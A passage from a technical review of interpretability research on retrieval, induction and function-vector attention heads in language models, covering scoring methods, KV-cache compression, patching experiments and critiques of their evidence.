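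Finding the right passage doesn't always improve accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B had a recall of 94.6% on CLIPPER with five chapters from each book, but its accuracy was 24.4%, slightly below the 25.2% it got from the full text. The small model could apparently locate the evidence but not use it.

Ranking documents remains the main use of QRHeads. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) uses 1,000 questions about stories to select 16 of them in Qwen3-4B, and *Re³Rank* (2026) also builds on them.

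### Separating the score from the data

Zhang and colleagues found QRHeads using a different score and different texts from those used to find copy-paste heads. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also computed QRscore on needle tests. They evaluated each set of 16 heads by its recall on LongMemEval and by how well it ranked documents on BEIR, a collection of search tasks (scored out of 100).

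| Score | Texts used to find the heads | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste | Needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore | Needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the score. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the new score raised LongMemEval recall by 9 points, and changing the texts added at most another 3.5. More natural texts improved LongMemEval recall mainly when they came from LongMemEval itself. Texts from Natural Questions added only half a point in either model.

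However, this comparison favours QRscore because the evaluation and the score both measure attention from the question to the relevant documents. A head that retrieves only while the model is answering would do badly here, even if it contributed a lot to the answer. The table shows that QRHeads are better at ranking documents for retrieval, but the needle ablation is better evidence that the model itself depends on them.

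Even for search, QRscore is limited because it doesn't penalise attention to irrelevant documents. Suppose one head gives 0.3 of its attention to the gold document and 0.6 to a distractor, while another gives 0.2 to the gold document and almost nothing to any other. The first has the higher QRscore but ranks the wrong document first. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) makes this point formally and proposes a score that compares attention to relevant and irrelevant documents.

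### Attention during the answer

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, also used attention mass but measured it while the model wrote its answer. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which held the answer. For each head, they summed the attention to that document and averaged it over the response tokens. They called the heads with the highest averages contextual heads. Of the model's 672 heads, 37 averaged above 0.1 and only 2 above 0.2.

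Zhu and colleagues then looked at questions the model could answer when it saw only the relevant document. The top contextual head gave this document 0.29 of its attention when the model answered correctly with all 20 documents present, and 0.11 when it answered wrongly. When the answer was wrong, the head gave more attention to one of the irrelevant documents.

To test whether attention causes the difference, the researchers changed it directly. They raised the total share of attention a head gave the relevant document from $\pi$ to $\pi^\tau$, then rescaled the head's other weights so that they all still summed to 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85. Doing this to the top 20 contextual heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model got when it saw only the relevant document. Cutting the same heads' attention to the document lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close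 to the 27.6% the model got without the document. A milder increase ($\tau = 0.3$) in fewer than 20 random heads made almost no difference.

The intervention doesn't change the OV circuits, so the improvement means that at least some of these heads write something useful when they attend to the right document, which the attention score alone couldn't have shown.

The method requires a label showing which document is relevant, so Zhu and colleagues also trained vectors that work without one. Adding these vectors to the heads' queries and keys increased attention to relevant text and raised accuracy from 59.4% to at most 67.1%. Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink.

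Two further scores come from work on saving memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. If only some heads need distant tokens, the others can discard most of their stored keys and values. In *Not All Heads Matter*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) wanted to divide the cache in proportion to each head's importance, but nearly 70% of heads had a copy-paste score of zero, so that score could not rank them. At each step, their method, HeadKV, takes the N tokens a head attends to most, where N is the number of tokens in the answer, and adds up the attention weights of those within the answer's span. Every head gets a base number of cache entries, plus more from a shared pool according to its score.

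Fu and colleagues also wrote new needles that contain a wrong answer, a right answer and a clue for choosing between them. Llama-3-8B averaged 30.38 on six question-answering datasets when the copy-paste score was used to allocate an average of 128 cache entries per head. The new score raised this to 31.04, and the new needles raised it to 32.00, close to the 32.90 of the full cache. For Mistral-7B, the three results were 31.01, 31.02 and 31.41. Here the choice of examples mattered more than the score, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. However, HeadKV changes only how attention is counted, while QRscore also changes when it is measured.

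*CompressKV* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum, adding up a head's attention over the whole answer span whenever the model generates a token from that span. In the paper's example, a head attends to "eat" and "a thing" while the model writes "sandwich", so it gets credit that it would not get under the copy-paste score. The top four heads in each layer determine which tokens all the heads in that layer keep. With 256 entries per layer, this raised Mistral-7B's average on the LongBench benchmark from 43.76 to 44.96, compared with 47.82 for the full cache. Disabling the top 20 heads sharply reduced needle accuracy and increased hallucinations.

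Lin and colleagues call these semantic retrieval heads, but the score can't establish that the heads respond to meaning. A head that attends to "eat" because that word is near "sandwich" scores the same as one that connects eating with food.

### Using QRHeads to redirect attention

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses QRHeads to redirect the whole model's attention. The paper begins with a puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links, finding the correct next link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% by attention, but the attention they gave it fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy. This suggests that the heads could still find the link but no longer attended to it strongly enough.

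At each step of generation, DySCO averages the attention of the QRHeads and blends it with the average from earlier steps. It selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for at least 95% of this blended attention (97.5% in some settings), with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It then adds $\log \beta$ to each selected token's pre-softmax attention score in every head of the model. This multiplies the token's weight by $\beta$ relative to unselected tokens.

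On puzzles of 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 33%. At 32,000 tokens, it raised that model's accuracy only from 1% to 2%, but the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21% to 33%. When Ye and colleagues used random heads instead of QRHeads, accuracy on the 16,000-token puzzles was 20%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the choice of heads. On LongBench v2, a set of more realistic questions, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 without DySCO, 47.0 with random heads and 51.2 with QRHeads, so nearly half of the gain there didn't require retrieval heads.

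DySCO, like passage ranking, uses QRHeads only as pointers. Their outputs don't affect which tokens are chosen, so an attention score is enough for this purpose, but not for explaining how the model produces its answer.

### Finding heads by their effect on the output

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that scores based on attention alone overlook the role of the value vectors. Their paper *DuoAttention*, which predates QRHead, avoids this problem by measuring how a head affects the model's output. It defines a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the output when it can attend only to recent tokens and attention sinks.

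They give each head $h$ a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its restricted output:

$$\text{output}_h = g_h \cdot \text{full}_h + (1 - g_h) \cdot \text{restricted}_h$$

All gates start at 1. The model reads a long text with ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in it and has to repeat them. Training adjusts only the gates, to minimise

$$\lVert H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{mixed}} \rVert^2 + 0.05 \sum_h |g_h|$$

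$H_{\text{full}}$ denotes the final hidden states at the passkey tokens without the gates, and $H_{\text{mixed}}$ denotes those states with the gates applied. The second term is a penalty that pushes every gate toward zero, so a gate stays high only if restricting its head would change the output enough to outweigh the penalty. Heads that share keys and values also share one gate.

With full attention in 25% of its heads, Llama-2-7B did about as well on long texts as it did unmodified. Llama-3-8B, whose heads share keys and values in groups, needed 50%. These percentages are much higher than the 3 to 6% of heads that pass the copy-paste threshold, but they aren't directly comparable because Xiao, Tang and colleagues choose how many heads to keep, and a whole group may keep full attention because of one head. In Mistral-7B, selecting heads with gates worked better than selecting them by attention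 patterns when both methods used the same passkeys.

The gates show that a head matters for this task, but not what it contributes. Repeating random words requires only literal retrieval, so heads that matter only for paraphrase or inference may get low gates. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the heads whose cache matters for reasoning, and reports that they differ from retrieval heads.

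### The same attention with different outputs

QRscore, HeadKV, CompressKV and the contextual score depend only on attention weights, so two heads with identical attention patterns get identical scores even if their OV circuits write different outputs.

The length correction that Elhage and colleagues used in their diagrams is a partial remedy. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had proposed it a year earlier:

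$$\lVert \alpha_j W_O v_j \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Summed over a passage, this lowers the score of a head that moves almost nothing, but it doesn't distinguish between heads that write equally long vectors in different directions. For example, four made-up heads each give half of their attention to "Yuki" when "Yuki" is the correct next token. For simplicity, the vectors have two dimensions. The first points along the unembedding vector of "Yuki", which has length 1, and the second is perpendicular to it.

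| Head | $W_O v_j$ | Attention | Weighted length | Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | (0, 6) | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (−6, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | −3 |
| D | (0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Attention scores can't distinguish heads A, B, C and D. Weighted length separates D from the others but gives A, B and C the same score, even though A promotes the answer, B has no direct effect on it, and C suppresses it. A length is never negative, so it can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the answer.

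Go and Park use a more elaborate length to decide which tokens to keep in the cache. They calculate how far a head's output would move if a token disappeared and the softmax redistributed its attention:

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j} \, \lVert W_O (\bar{v} - v_j) \rVert$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the head's attention-weighted average of the value vectors. This captures the indirect effect of attention sinks, so it would rate the start marker in the first section's made-up head as important. But it would do so whether deleting the marker raised the head's contribution to "Yuki" or lowered it.

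Scores taken during the answer can include direction if each attention weight is replaced with the contribution $u_y \cdot o_j$. Gema and colleagues do this in LOCOS and compare it with an attention-only control. The same replacement doesn't work for QRscore. At most question tokens, the model is predicting the next word of the question, so what a head writes there can reach the answer only if later heads read it.

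## Measuring retrieval heads at each generated token

The scores described so far average a head's behaviour over many tokens or questions, and researchers then keep a fixed list of the highest-scoring heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026; not the CompressKV group) argue that no such list describes what a model does at a particular token. Their results support only the weaker claim that the active heads change from token to token, because nearly all of those heads come from a pool small enough to list.

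In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that a few heads copied something in every test and others copied only certain phrases. Lin and colleagues later measured this variation at every generated token in five open models released between 2023 and 2025.

### Scoring a single step

For needle tests, researchers apply the copy-paste test to each generated token separately, without averaging. A head scores 1 and counts as active at each step where it passes, and scores 0 otherwise. This distinguishes heads that an average would not, such as one that copies every other word of the needle and one that copies only the first half.

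A yes-or-no test can also exaggerate change. A head that gives "Yuki" 0.20 of its attention at two steps goes from active to inactive if the attention sink's share rises from 0.19 to 0.21 between them.

The copy test doesn't suit HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For these, Lin and colleagues use the share of a head's attention that falls on the supporting facts $F$, leaving out attention sinks and a window of recent tokens:

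$$S_{\text{facts}}(h,t) = \frac{\sum_{j \in F} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \notin \text{sinks or recent window}} \alpha_j}$$

A head that gives 0.70 of its attention to the sink, 0.10 to recent words, 0.15 to the facts and 0.05 to everything else scores 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Unlike plain attention mass, this score doesn't fall when a head attends mostly to the sink. But a head with 0.98 on the sink, 0.015 on the facts and 0.005 elsewhere also scores 0.75, though it probably contributes very little.

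### How much the active heads change

On needle tests, Llama-3.1-8B had an average of about 13 active heads per step, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Over all steps, 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for sets with no heads in common to 1 for identical sets.

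| Model | Active heads per step | Active at least once | Similarity to fixed top 20 | Similarity between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

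The low similarity between consecutive steps is good evidence that heads take turns, although the similarity is low partly because the number of active heads changes. If 5 heads are active at one step and 21 at the next, the similarity can't exceed 5/21, or about 0.24, even if all five stay active.

### A ceiling on the similarity

Lin and colleagues also tried longer fixed lists. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity fell from 0.35 with the top 20 heads to 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.12 with the top 100. They conclude that the active heads aren't just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool. But comparing a small set with a much larger one necessarily lowers Jaccard similarity. The calculation below is not in the paper but needs only its published averages.

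Suppose $n$ heads are active at a step and $i$ of them are on a fixed list of $k$ heads. The two sets together contain $k + n - i$ different heads, so the similarity is

$$J = \frac{i}{k + n - i}$$

If every active head is on the list, then $i = n$ and $J = n/k$. With 12.97 active heads on average and a list of 100, the average similarity can't exceed 12.97/100, or 0.1297. The appendix reports 0.1236, which is 95% of the maximum.

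The number of active heads on the list also has a minimum. Since $n$ is never smaller than $i$, $J$ is at most $i/k$, and so $i$ is at least $kJ$. On average, then, at least 100 × 0.1236 = 12.36 of the 12.97 active heads are in the top 100. This holds however much the number of active heads varies between steps, as long as both published averages cover the same steps. Applying $kJ$ to the appendix's figures for all five models gives these minimum shares:

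| Model | Active heads in top 20 | In top 50 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | at least 54% | at least 81% | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | at least 65% | at least 91% | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | at least 67% | at least 90% | at least 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | at least 60% | at least 89% | at least 99% |

These figures support using a larger fixed pool, although Lin and colleagues cite them against it. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 138 of the 238 heads that were ever active are outside the top 100, but together they account for at most 0.61 active heads per step. A list of 100 heads therefore misses little, while a list of 20 misses a lot, though it's debatable whether 100 is only "slightly" more than 20. But about 87 of the 100 heads are idle at any given step, so the longer list can't show which ones the model is using.

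Lin and colleagues also report the entropy of the activations, which measures how evenly they are spread over heads. The value for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.82, fits the calculation and is what an even spread over about 45 heads would give. The value for Llama-2-13B is 4.90, but if 98.7% of activations come from 100 heads and the rest from the other 72, the entropy can be at most about 4.67. Either the paper computed the two statistics on different bases or one of them is wrong.

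### Masking the heads that just copied

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for each token. They let it generate a token normally, noted which heads passed the copy test, and discarded the token. Then they masked those heads and had the model generate it again. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random.

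The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier (a UUID), which the model couldn't have seen in training. With haystacks of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, masking the active heads made Llama-3.1-8B fail at almost every length and depth. Masking heads from the fixed list, or random heads, made it fail at only some. Masking active heads also did the most damage on HotpotQA, where the texts were under 4,000 tokens. For that test, Lin and colleagues chose the active heads by how much they attended to the supporting facts.

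The needle comparison favours a large effect because the two-pass method selects heads that attended to the token the model had just produced. Disabling every head that is copying the right token should hurt, whichever heads those are. The fixed list isn't selected this way, so many of its heads are inactive at a given step. If every step had exactly 12.97 active heads, a similarity of 0.35 would mean that only 8.6 of the top 20 were active. The two conditions also mask the same number of heads only on average. At a step with 25 active heads, the two-pass method masks all 25, while the fixed-list condition still masks about 13. A fairer test would choose the heads before the model produces the token, or mask equal numbers of active heads.

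Accuracy on identifiers is also a strict measure, since one wrong character counts as a complete failure. If masking left each of 20 tokens with a 90% chance of being right, the model would reproduce the whole string only 12% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether heads on the fixed list compensate when active heads are masked. They masked $k$ active heads and counted how many of the top 20 heads on the list became active only afterwards, taking the highest count at any step of each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this count averaged between 4.5 and 7 with 5 or more heads masked, yet accuracy fell from 100% to zero by $k = 20$. They infer that heads on the fixed list can't replace the ones active at a given moment.

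However, at least 7 of the 13 heads active at a typical step are in the top 20. Masking the active heads also removes many of the best heads on the fixed list, so the experiment mostly shows that the remaining heads aren't enough. The damage also varies by model. On HotpotQA, masking up to 70 heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from roughly 70 to 10, but Qwen3-8B's only from roughly 75 to 50.

### Predicting which heads will be active

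Lin and colleagues then asked whether the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next token's logits, also indicates which heads will retrieve. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the hidden state's dimensions and of the heads' scores that correlate most strongly. On needle tests, the strongest correlation was 0.97 at the same step, 0.93 one step ahead and 0.74 ten steps ahead. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.86 at the same step to 0.71 ten steps ahead.

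They interpret this as an internal planning mechanism, though there is a simpler explanation. The needle always has the same form, so a hidden state that encodes "the identifier starts here" is enough to predict copying for the next several steps. The method also reports the best-correlated combination it can find, which might reflect little more than whether the model is copying.

They also trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict each head's score from the hidden state at the same step. On needle tests, its F1 score for identifying active heads was between 0.80 and 0.86 across the five models. On HotpotQA, it explained between 72% and 81% of the variance in the scores. The final hidden state comes after all the heads have written to it, so the network isn't predicting their scores in advance. That state also largely determines the next token, which the copy test depends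 on.

### Choosing heads during retrieval

Even a prediction for the current step can be useful if it helps the model find the right passage. Lin and colleagues tested this by adapting DRAGIN, a method for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up text while it writes. Their version hides the HotpotQA passages while the model drafts an answer. When an algorithm flags a likely hallucination, the system goes back to the start of that sentence and uses the attention of five heads to choose parts of the passages. The model then rewrites the sentence with only those parts visible.

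The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer. The trained network selected the heads in the "predicted" column separately at each retrieval.

| Model | Predicted heads | Fixed list | Fixed random heads | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 39.8 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4 | 42.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
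| Llama-2-13B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Choosing heads anew at each token beat the fixed list by 5.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but the fixed list did better by 4.4 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Lin and colleagues suggest that each head in Llama-3.2-3B has to serve several functions because the model has the fewest layers and heads of the five. But Phi-4-mini isn't much larger, and choosing heads anew did slightly better on it. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the gaps on the other three models are between 3 and 8 questions and could easily be noise.

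The gain on Llama-3.1-8B also depends on using exactly five heads. With ten heads, the predicted heads scored 28.6 and the fixed list 28.0. With twenty, the scores were 29.2 and 28.2. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to including idle heads. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their count of 13 active heads per step, although the count comes from needle tests and HotpotQA may need fewer.

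### Fixed lists that still work

Choosing heads once per answer may be enough. The active heads change when the model starts to answer, and Go and Park found that they also change at tokens that only carry formatting, such as punctuation or programming keywords. Across tokens with content, their ranking of heads was fairly stable. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the ranking at the first generated token had a correlation of only 0.41 with the ranking over the whole answer, compared with 0.77 at the first content token, about five tokens later.

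This is consistent with the turnover that Lin and colleagues measured, because a ranking of all heads can stay similar while the few that pass a strict copy test change. But it suggests that some of the turnover matters little in practice. PeekKV, Go and Park's method for saving memory, divides the cache among heads based on one content token. With a tenth of the full cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9 on the RULER benchmark using PeekKV, compared with 80.6 using HeadKV's fixed list. When Go and Park took both the token scores and the head scores from the prompt instead, the result fell to 78.7, and the change in head scores caused nearly all of the drop. On one set of tool-calling tasks, however, the fixed list did slightly better (43 against 40).

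The relevant text can also change while the heads stay the same. DySCO uses one fixed list of QRHeads to select a new set of tokens at every step. When Ye and colleagues used the same heads to select tokens only once, at the start, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 16,000-token puzzles fell from 33% to 23%.

Fixed lists also transfer between contexts of different lengths. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted QRscore to models that read both text and images, and kept the top 5% of heads. Averaged over six models, the lists for 8,000-token and 128,000-token contexts shared 71% of their heads for finding text and 60% for finding images. When they masked the heads found at 8,000 tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on contexts of 100,000 tokens or more still fell to 9.1% for text and zero for images.

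Li and colleagues masked these heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered, because masking them only during the answer did much less damage. Some retrieval therefore happens before the first answer token, and a score computed only at generated tokens can't detect it.

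## Patching experiments that find heads carrying word meanings and tasks

Most of the scores so far start from attention. Activation patching instead copies a head's output from one run of the model into another, and the measured effect includes whatever later layers do with that output.

Researchers have used patching to find heads that carry a word's meaning largely independently of its spelling, and heads that carry the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of each word.

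### Copying a word as a whole

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. This works for repeating a text but not for translating it, because a phrase and its translation can have different numbers of tokens, like the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

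Their test uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which consists of "w", "ax" and "wing". The first line of the clean prompt is a series of random tokens $x_1 \dots x_n$ followed by "waxwing". The second line repeats the random tokens, written $x'_1 \dots x'_n$, and ends with "w". The corrupted prompt has the same second line, but its first line consists of other random tokens, so nothing in the prompt suggests that "ax" comes after "w".

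Testing a head takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the head's output at $x'_n$, the position just before the final "w".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing the head's output at $x'_n$ with the recorded one.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" at the next position.

The concept-copying score averages this rise over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and phrases, where $c_2$ is the second token of each:

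$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \Big[ P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, } h \text{ patched at } x'_n) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big]$$

The token that follows $x'_n$ is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would carry "w" at that position. But both prompts already end with "w", so carrying it again wouldn't make "ax" more likely. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head must have carried information about the rest of the word, and a later layer must have read it from the position of "w". Feucht and colleagues infer that the head carries the whole word.

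A head might instead carry the next few tokens as a list, whatever they mean. To check this, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens. Some heads raised the probability of the second random token, but in each of the four models, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. The researchers didn't measure the third token, so the claim that the head carries the entire word is still an inference.

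They scored ordinary copying in the same way, using a set $R$ of random sequences and the first token $r_1$ of each sequence:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \Big[ P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, } h \text{ patched at } x'_n) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big]$$

Here the model makes the prediction at $x'_n$, so the head can affect it directly. Feucht and colleagues use the term "concept induction heads" for the heads that score highest on the first measure, and "token induction heads" for those that score highest on the second. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

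The concept-copying effects are tiny. The top head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, and the next head's effect was about a tenth as large. Scores this small may still rank the heads correctly, but disabling many heads at once gives better evidence that they matter.

### Where the two kinds of head attend

A head that copies a whole word should read from the word's last token, because the model hasn't processed the full word before that point. Feucht and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to the last token of an upcoming word, and how much it gave to the next token in a random sequence. They weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, which reduces the influence of attention sinks.

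When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", its token induction heads attended to "window" and its concept induction heads to "ane", the last of the word's three tokens. Across all the model's heads, token copying had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, while concept copying had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the end of the word, so attention accounts for about 40% of the variance in token copying but only 19% in concept copying. Choosing heads by their attention to word endings would therefore give a rather different list from choosing them by patching.

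This may be partly because a model can guess a word before reaching its end. After the tokens "window" and "p", it may already represent "windowpane", so a head could read the meaning from the "p" token. Some heads also do both jobs. For example, one of the three strongest token induction heads in Llama-2-7B also attends to word endings.

### Disabling token and concept induction heads

Feucht and colleagues next gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list held translations, synonyms or antonyms of the first, or repeated it with or without capital letters. In one version the items were random tokens, which have no meaning to copy. The researchers disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text.

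In Llama-2-7B, disabling concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. Disabling token induction heads made the model fail at copying random tokens and had little effect on the other tasks. The model could still copy English words after either intervention, presumably because each kind of head can do this without the other. The effects of the two interventions differed less for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

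With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Given a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest, keeping most of the sense. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line, though the other models' attempts weren't equivalent. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people understand words they can't read aloud correctly. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" after a brain injury.

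These examples seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that masking copy-paste heads ruined a paraphrase. But Wu and colleagues masked 100 heads in a different model, and their score may also select some concept induction heads. When a word is a single token, a concept induction head that attends to the end of the word attends to that token, so it passes the copy-paste test.

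The results for Pythia-6.9B are less clear. Disabling its token induction heads also damaged translations, synonyms and antonyms, and disabling 32 of them made its paraphrases lose much of the original meaning. With only 16 disabled and a few words of the sentence supplied, it copied more faithfully. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. OLMo-2-7B also showed some mixing, since disabling its concept induction heads made it worse at copying random tokens.

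### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept induction heads carry meanings, their output should also work in another language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate a word from Spanish to Italian and another to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They recorded the outputs of the concept induction heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second.

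When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child" instead of translating the Japanese word. The patch changed the meaning of the answer but not its language. Patching worked best with about 80 heads at once. It also worked in Llama-3-8B and with other sets of languages, though less well with some of them.

The patching result is stronger evidence than the ablations about what the heads carry. A failure to translate after an ablation could have many causes, but producing the right word in a third language requires information about the word's meaning. Because the experiment patches the 80 heads together, it measures only their joint effect and doesn't show that each head carries meaning.

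There is also evidence from the heads' weights. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added together the output and value matrices of the top 80 concept induction heads in Llama-2-7B:

$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{top 80}} W_O^h W_V^h$$

Multiplying the model's vector for a word by $L$ should keep the information that these heads normally pass on and suppress the rest. The researchers then tried analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the right answer is Beijing. They counted a result as correct if the nearest vector among the words in the task was the one for the right answer. Accuracy was 80% after multiplying by $L$ and 47% with the original vectors. A matrix built from token induction heads did better on analogies that depend on spelling, such as coding − code + dance.

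This supports the distinction between the two kinds of head without patching, because it uses their OV circuits directly. But even with the better of the two matrices, the method did worse on some simple grammatical analogies than on analogies about capital cities, and the nearest vector often belonged to a word already in the analogy.

### Heads that carry the task

A prompt such as "tall: short, early: late, clean:" demonstrates a task without naming it, and a capable model answers "dirty". Function-vector heads carry information about which task to do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using a score that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024.

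They first averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, as in "tall: late, early: short, clean:", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer when the head's average output replaces its output on the shuffled prompt:

$$\text{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; h := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

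Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer and $\bar{a}_t$ is the head's average output for task $t$. Because $\bar{a}_t$ is averaged over prompts about many different words, it contains little information about the particular answer "dirty". It mostly retains what those prompts have in common, including the task.

To test whether the heads carry enough information to specify a task, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network. In most of the models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. The main exception was Pythia-2.8B.

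The function-vector heads were mostly different from the induction heads, which Yin and Steinhardt scored by their attention on repeated random tokens. The top 2% of each kind had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Some of the zeros mean little, because the top 2% in the smallest model is a single head. But the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and vice versa.

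### Which heads matter for learning from examples

This relationship complicates ablations, because disabling induction heads also disables some heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt first found that disabling either kind of head reduced accuracy on 19 tasks more than disabling random heads did, and that disabling function-vector heads had the larger effect. They then repeated the experiment, but left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa.

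In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either kind of head had similar effects.

This comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers to prompts with examples and then tested them on the same kind of prompt. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which prevents the simplest form of circularity. But they selected induction heads by attention alone, so some of those heads might have written little that was useful.

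The result also depends on how one measures learning from context. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as model size increased. This makes sense if predicting ordinary text often involves repeated names and phrases. The two findings are compatible because repeating a name and working out a task from examples are different abilities.

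### Separating the task from the word

Translating a word requires information about both its meaning and the target language. Feucht and colleagues found that disabling function-vector heads damaged translation, much as disabling concept induction heads did. These ablations therefore can't show which heads carry the meaning and which carry the task.

When the researchers moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7B translated the German word into English. The patch changed the output language but kept the word's meaning, the opposite of what happened with concept induction heads. The method doesn't work for every pair of tasks, since the same patch from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't change the output to Italian.

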